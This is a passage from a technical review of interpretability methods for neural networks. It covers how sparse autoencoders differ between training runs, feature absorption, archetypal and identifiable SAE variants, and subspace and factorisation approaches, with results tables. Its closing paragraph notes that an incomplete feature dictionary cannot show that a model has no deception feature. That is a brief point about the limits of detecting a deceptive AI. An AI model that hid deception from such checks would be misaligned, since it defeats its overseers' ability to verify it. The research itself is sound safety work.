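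Saini and colleagues compared layers of image classifiers by the similarity of their $C$ matrices, and tested this measure against linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), a common alternative based on inner products. They removed principal components from a layer and checked whether each similarity measure tracked the resulting change in a linear probe's accuracy, with a correlation of $-1$ being ideal. When they removed weaker components, average correlations for the $C$-based measure were between $-0.93$ and $-0.96$, while those for linear CKA were between $-0.44$ and $-0.62$ and varied greatly. When they added the strongest components one by one, linear CKA did slightly better on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and worse on CIFAR-100.

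Saini and colleagues measured class structure by reconstructing each input from the members of one class at a time and assigning it to the class with the smallest error. This requires class labels but no trained classifier. Classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. Networks trained with half their labels randomised resembled normally trained ones until the last few layers. In the networks with random labels, this method's accuracy correlated with linear-probe accuracy across layers at 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for a similar method based on inner products. However, the accuracy of both the reconstruction method and the linear probe can change steadily with depth, so a high correlation does not mean that they depend on the same structure.

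They also found no meaningful differences, with either similarity measure, between normally trained networks and those trained on random labels when the networks used rational functions instead of ReLUs. Clusters in activations may come from the inputs. *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure* (Rupashree and colleagues, 2026) showed that certain networks preserve the clusters already present in their data. Running the same analysis on the raw inputs would therefore be a useful control.

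Scale is a problem too. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025) points out that the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs, and that standard methods cannot handle a new input without solving the problem again.

### Robust PCA is largely missing

Very little published work seems to apply robust PCA, or any other nuclear-norm method, directly to language-model activations for interpretability. Researchers split weight matrices into sparse and low-rank parts to make models smaller. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a survey of compression methods, describes one such method, which uses activations only to rescale the weights before splitting them. These results don't show whether the low-rank part of an activation matrix would contain meaningful features.

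A practical reason for the gap is that researchers can usually record every activation, and on complete data with squared error the nuclear norm gives the same directions as an SVD. Robust PCA would help only if a sparse set of unusual entries hid a low-rank pattern, and nobody appears to have tested this systematically for language models.

### Rank, starting point and sample

None of these methods has a reliable rule for choosing the number of atoms. In the MLP experiments, using more atoms usually improved detection, but at layer 12 of Gemma it worsened it. Increasing the number of regions in the mixtures from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve steering. Explained variance gives a rough estimate of a subspace's dimension, but the estimate depends on the inputs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* found that explaining 90% of the variance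 in GPT-2 activations took 14 principal components for prompts about time and 33 for prompts about places.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva compared random starts for semi-nonnegative factorisation with starts based on an SVD or K-means. Average detection and steering scores in Llama were mostly similar, though K-means starts converged in about 1,500 iterations on average and random ones in about 3,300. The runs may still have found different atoms. Researchers could test this by matching atoms between runs, as they already do for SAEs.

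The sample matters more in these experiments than it does for a typical SAE. Two hundred sentences about 20 concepts probably contain a few thousand tokens, fewer than Llama has neurons in one MLP. A factorisation can only find concepts that appear in the sample, and it may merge concepts that happen to appear together. A narrow sample is useful for studying one topic, because a few hundred atoms can cover that topic in detail, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a list of everything a layer represents.

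Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-nonnegative factorisation can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but that large-scale comparisons remain limited. They also report that classical dictionary learning is slower than SAEs but sometimes produces better dictionaries. Researchers still disagree about which methods are best for steering, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

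### Does the model use the factors?

Most of the interventions so far add a direction to the activations. They show that the direction can change the output, but the model may rarely produce it that strongly on its own. The swaps in the city experiments are better evidence because they insert values that the model computed for another real input, but they cover only a few variables that the researchers chose in advance.

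Deleting an atom would test more directly whether ordinary behaviour depends on it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses semi-nonnegative factorisation to find groups of MLP neurons linked to a concept, then removes them by editing the model's weights. Such an edit would show that the model uses a particular atom only if it impaired related behaviour more than removing a random neuron group of similar size and activity did, and left unrelated behaviour intact.

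## How far can the features of a sparse autoencoder be trusted?

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may depend on its random initialization, so that another training run would produce different ones. Features that appear in every run may still be wrong, because they can reduce the training loss without matching the network's structure. Comparing runs therefore reveals features that depend on the initialization, but not errors that all the runs share.

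### How much changes between runs

The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries means pairing up their atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner whether they paired encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the atoms were shared, even though a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

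Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of atoms found in a single run. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in one run still had no match in any of the other eight. Runs shared fewer atoms when dictionaries were wider or more atoms were active per input, and more when training was longer.

Many of the unmatched atoms looked like good features. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted well where it would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but the atom paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful.

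Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each atom reappears. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above 42%, perhaps partly because they compared only decoder directions and used a dictionary half as wide. The average also hides a split. About half the atoms were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The shares depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity:

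| SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The $\ell_1$ penalty is a convex substitute for the number of active atoms, which a top-k SAE limits directly. Learning the dictionary and code together is still a non-convex problem, so convexity alone doesn't explain the stability. The $\ell_1$ SAE was more stable but explained less variance with 91 active atoms than the top-k SAE did with 32. More training didn't eliminate the instability of top-k SAEs, whose unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

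### What the unstable atoms are

To see whether the unstable atoms matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable and unstable atoms from the reconstructions in separate tests. They deleted four times as many unstable atoms, because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Deleting the unstable atoms barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly affected the language model's predictions, while deleting the stable atoms did much more damage. Unstable atoms also tended to respond to superficial patterns: 39% of their automatic explanations contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable atoms.

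These are averages over ordinary text, however. A feature active on one token in a thousand can matter a great deal on that token yet barely affect the average, so the result offers little reassurance to someone looking for rare behaviour.

The leading singular vectors of one run's unstable atoms approximated the unstable atoms of other runs well, so these atoms were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same subspace but learn different directions within it, much as low-rank factorisation determines a subspace but not the individual features in it. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an atom for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

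In GPT-2, the shared subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. The effective rank of the unstable atoms (a smoothed count of the directions they occupy) is about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable atoms. Activations are also more concentrated in some directions than others, and any dictionary trained on them will reflect this. The overlap between runs may therefore come partly from the overall distribution of activations, and it doesn't establish that the network uses the shared subspace as a unit.

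When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability is some evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. A good automatic explanation alone is poor evidence of this, because explanations could still score well on the random network.

### How training gets stuck

Paulo and Belrose blame the differences between runs on the many local optima of a non-convex loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed this loss for a whole family of methods:

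$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x_{\text{out}}-W\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{in}})\big\|_2^2.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps some entries and sets the others to zero, as ReLU and top-k do. In an SAE, $x_{\text{out}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are the same activation. A *transcoder* predicts the output of an MLP from its input, and a *crosscoder* reconstructs several layers from one shared code.

Tang and colleagues assume that features are so sparse that inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. The approximate loss is then *piecewise biconvex*. Within each piece, the set of features that each atom responds to stays the same, and the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed.

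Within a piece, training can reach a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. The bad local minimum in the earlier two-feature example was similar, with one atom halfway between the features and the other never active. Tang and colleagues proved that such a point exists for every grouping that assigns each feature to exactly one atom, puts at least two features on the same atom, and can be produced by some encoder.

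Training can revive dead atoms, which are never active, by resetting them. In an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B, this led to a lower final loss.

Zero reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right features either. A ReLU SAE with $2d$ atoms can use each coordinate direction and its opposite, since every number is its positive part minus its negative part. This reconstructs any activation perfectly but reveals nothing about the features that produced it. Only sparsity can exclude such a solution. The recovery theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* assumes at most one active feature per input and no positive inner products between atoms. If the encoder reads each feature along its own atom, these conditions ensure that an active feature gives every other atom a reading of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero.

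### A benchmark and a remedy with known directions

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is zero 99% of the time. They trained models with 16,000 atoms and counted a feature as recovered if an encoder direction was close enough to it. They also tested *feature anchoring*, which adds a penalty that pulls a few encoder and decoder directions towards features the researcher already knows.

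| Method | Features recovered | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k SAE | 84.90% | 87.63% |
| Batch top-k SAE | 84.80% | 89.38% |
| Transcoder | 23.60% | 25.05% |
| Crosscoder | 56.42% | 57.71% |

The gains are small, and part of them is automatic because the score also counts the anchored features. The ReLU SAE used 2,787 atoms to describe an average input, which contained only about 10 active features. It was therefore barely sparse, and the zeros for ReLU SAEs are weak evidence about well-tuned ones.

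The benchmark is also far from the regime the theory describes. With 1,000 independent features, each active 1% of the time, only about one input in 2,300 has exactly one active feature. The theory may still describe the traps correctly, but these experiments don't test the approximation behind it.

Anchoring appeared to help more on real data. Tang and colleagues used image embeddings from the vision-language model CLIP and treated the average embedding of each ImageNet class as a true feature. Anchoring a top-k SAE to 30 of these averages, or 3% of the classes, raised recovery from 0% to 24%. However, the same atom can count as a match for several classes. If the averages for similar classes are close together, an anchor for one breed of dog could count as recovering many breeds. It is also unclear whether an SAE should contain class averages.

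### Why "dog" and "labrador" can't coexist

Some errors occur no matter how well an SAE is trained. One is *feature splitting*, described earlier, in which wider SAEs replace a broad feature with narrower ones. Another is *feature absorption*, in which the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that stays off for the word "short" because an atom specific to "short" is active instead.

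A small example shows why this lowers the loss. Let "dog" lie along $(1,0)$ and let "labrador" add $(0,1)$, so that a labrador gives the activation $(1,1)$ and any other dog gives $(1,0)$. With one atom for each feature, the code entries for a labrador sum to 2. Now tilt the labrador atom 5 degrees towards the dog atom. It then supplies a little of the dog direction, so the dog atom can be less active and the sum drops to 1.92. As the tilt increases, the reconstruction stays perfect and the sum keeps falling, until the labrador atom points along $(1,1)$ and reconstructs the labrador activation alone, with a sum of 1.41. The dog atom is then active only for dogs that are not labradors.

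The hierarchy makes this possible with only two atoms. If $(0,1)$ sometimes occurred alone, the dictionary would need a third atom to represent it.

Dorrell's optimality condition, mentioned earlier, excludes hierarchies for the same reason. For two atoms $j$ and $k$ that are sometimes both off, it is

$$1-\cos\theta_{jk}\ \le\ \max_{i:\,z_{ji}=0}\ \frac{z_{ki}}{\mathrm{mean}(z_k)},$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the atoms and the mean is over all inputs, including those where atom $k$ is off. The right-hand side asks how strongly atom $k$ is ever active while atom $j$ is off. For "labrador" and "dog" the answer is zero, so two different atoms can't pass. Mutually exclusive features with orthogonal atoms always pass, provided that sometimes none of them is active. Splitting and absorption both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories.

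Features missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can also distort the ones it learns. If the dictionary has a "dog" atom but no "labrador" atom, tilting the dog atom towards the missing labrador direction lowers the loss, so a feature that appears to represent only "dog" may also partly represent "labrador".

Tang and colleagues describe absorption as one of the suboptimal solutions in which training can get stuck. If this fully explained absorption, better optimisation would remove it. In Dorrell's account, absorption lowers the loss, so better optimisation would make it more common, and only a different objective would help. The dog example supports Dorrell's account for SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The top-k objective favours absorption for a similar reason, because describing a labrador with one atom frees another for something else.

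### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms when he tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on the kind of text it was trained on. Those pairs came from about 3,700 atoms that were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. When he lowered the cutoff to 0.2%, he still found none among 77 million pairs.

The test is easy to pass, though. An atom that is active at a constant strength on 0.5% of tokens has a mean of 0.005 times that strength. The left-hand side of the condition is at most 2, so a single token with the child active at 1% of its usual strength and the parent off is enough to pass. A dictionary could contain thousands of nearly perfect hierarchies and still pass. The result is consistent with the theory, but a noisy encoder could also have produced it.

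Violations did appear when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Many of these violations came from single atoms that were active almost all the time. At layer 6, one parent atom accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. On the training layer, it was active on 6 to 38% of tokens near the start of a passage, but at layer 6 it was active on all of them, so every other atom specific to early tokens became its child.

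The violations on French, German and code had a similar cause, and English Wikipedia produced none. One atom responds to foreign words inside English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so widely that an atom for "as" and "like" is never active without it. In Python code, an atom for stray spaces became the parent of one that normally responds to islands and beaches, which clearly does not reflect how the network organizes these concepts.

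Dorrell suggests using the condition to check, with little compute, whether an SAE suits the data. In these tests, reconstruction error was more sensitive than the condition. It roughly doubled at layers 7 and 9, where there were no violations, and was highest at layer 10, where there were only three. The condition has the advantage of identifying which atoms have changed their meaning.

Dorrell states other limits of the theory. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and it describes codes chosen freely rather than by a particular encoder. The tests on larger sets of atoms covered only a small selection of them, and found no violations on the training text but a few on code.

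### Building atoms from the data

One remedy for instability is to restrict where atoms can go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, which places it in the convex hull of the data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so they first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres. If the centres are the columns of a matrix $C$, the dictionary is

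$$W=CA+\Lambda,$$

where each column of $A$ contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets atoms leave the hull slightly. Training adjusts $A$ and $\Lambda$ but not $C$.

They compared methods on the vision model DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms. Stability here is the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
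|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| ReLU SAE with $\ell_1$ penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 |

The archetypal SAE is far more stable than the top-k SAE and reconstructs almost equally well. Its low stable rank, shown in the last column, suggests one reason. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For unit-length atoms, a value of 5.9 means that a single direction accounts for 17% of the dictionary's squared size, compared with 0.7% for the top-k SAE. Atoms that share a large component will resemble each other across runs even if they otherwise differ. Runs that use the same cluster centres also build their atoms from the same points. A comparison with randomly chosen averages of the centres would show how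 much of the 0.927 would arise without training.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. PCA returns the same directions every time, but in the earlier two-feature example neither direction was a feature. Fel and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the atoms matched the directions that each model's final layer uses to recognise classes. With 32,000 atoms, the average best cosine similarity for a standard vision transformer rose from 0.29 to 0.50 at the loosest setting of $\Lambda$. This match is better evidence than stability because the network certainly uses those directions.

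Another test measured whether any single atom could detect each object in collages of four objects. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% for a top-k SAE to 94%. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, so the top-k SAE did poorly and the improvement is substantial.

The restriction can also exclude the true atoms. If every input mixes two features, no average of inputs points along either one. In the earlier example, the data lay between 17 and 36 degrees, so the true atoms at 0 and 53 degrees were outside the hull. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations first, which puts the origin inside the hull. Atoms can then point in any direction, but those pointing far from the data must be very short. All their experiments used vision models, and the method may work less well on language-model activations, which have dozens of active features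 per token.

### A stable dictionary with an unstable code

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still encode the same input differently. Take atoms along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$, all scaled to unit length. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms, and also 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the activation exactly, but they share no atoms. The training objective of a top-k SAE doesn't favor either code. Nelson and colleagues proved that for any encoder whose dictionary contains atoms arranged like this in a plane, there is another encoder that is equally accurate but sometimes activates different atoms. They constructed the dictionary in their proof to produce this problem, so the theorem shows that it can occur, but not how common it is.

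The identifiable SAE (iSAE) is designed to make both the dictionary and the code more consistent. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code by absolute value, including negative ones, so it doesn't need pairs of opposite atoms. A penalty discourages overlap among atoms that are likely to be active together. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

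On synthetic data with random signed codes, iSAE-ME came close to perfection, with a matched cosine of 0.999 between dictionaries and almost identical codes. Results on Pythia-160M were different. In this table, code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| Model | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
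| Signed top-k | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each token has 40 active atoms, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two top-k SAEs agree on about 23 of them. Allowing negative entries raises this to about 31. This gain is the largest in the table and doesn't depend on the new penalty. No variant improved on the top-k SAE in both error and code overlap. The same was true on DINOv2, although the penalty did raise the overlap there, from 0.524 to 0.585.

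Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability is mostly an optimisation problem. Real activations may instead have no unique sparse description. The synthetic data was constructed to have one, so success on that data can't show which explanation is right.

Their theorem that accurate, well-conditioned SAEs must nearly agree assumes that, for each atom, some pairs of inputs have only that atom active in common. A "labrador" atom that never occurs without "dog" violates this assumption, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". A dictionary that has absorbed the hierarchy, so that its "dog" atom is inactive on labradors, can satisfy it. Two SAEs could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and agree on an atom for "dog, but not a labrador".

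### Does it matter if the answer isn't unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Barez and colleagues recommend calling it one valid approximate decomposition. Nelson and colleagues object that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they can't both be correct.

Two runs of a sparse autoencoder can sometimes learn different features and both be right. If a concept occupies a plane, different runs may reasonably choose different atoms within it, just as a map can use either north and east or north-east and north-west as its axes. The claim that holds across runs is then about the plane. But a "dog" atom that stays off for labradors is a bad dog detector, however many other decompositions exist. To catch such gaps, Barez and colleagues describe training a linear probe for the concept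 and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the atom is off.

Less stable SAEs can also be as useful as more stable ones. On Pythia, the four SAEs in the table above scored between 0.906 and 0.909 when researchers used a few of their atoms to predict known concepts, despite large differences in code overlap. Switching off atoms to remove a misleading association from a classifier worked best with the ordinary top-k SAE. Someone who needs a classifier or a steering direction can test an atom on that task without checking whether another run would have found it. The test should involve interventions, however, because even random networks can yield plausible explanations. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether deleting the atom removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

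Uniqueness matters more when the claim is about the whole dictionary. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Such a list would have to be complete, but a third of the atoms in one Pythia SAE were missing from eight others trained on the same data. Failing to find a feature for deception in one dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the model has none.
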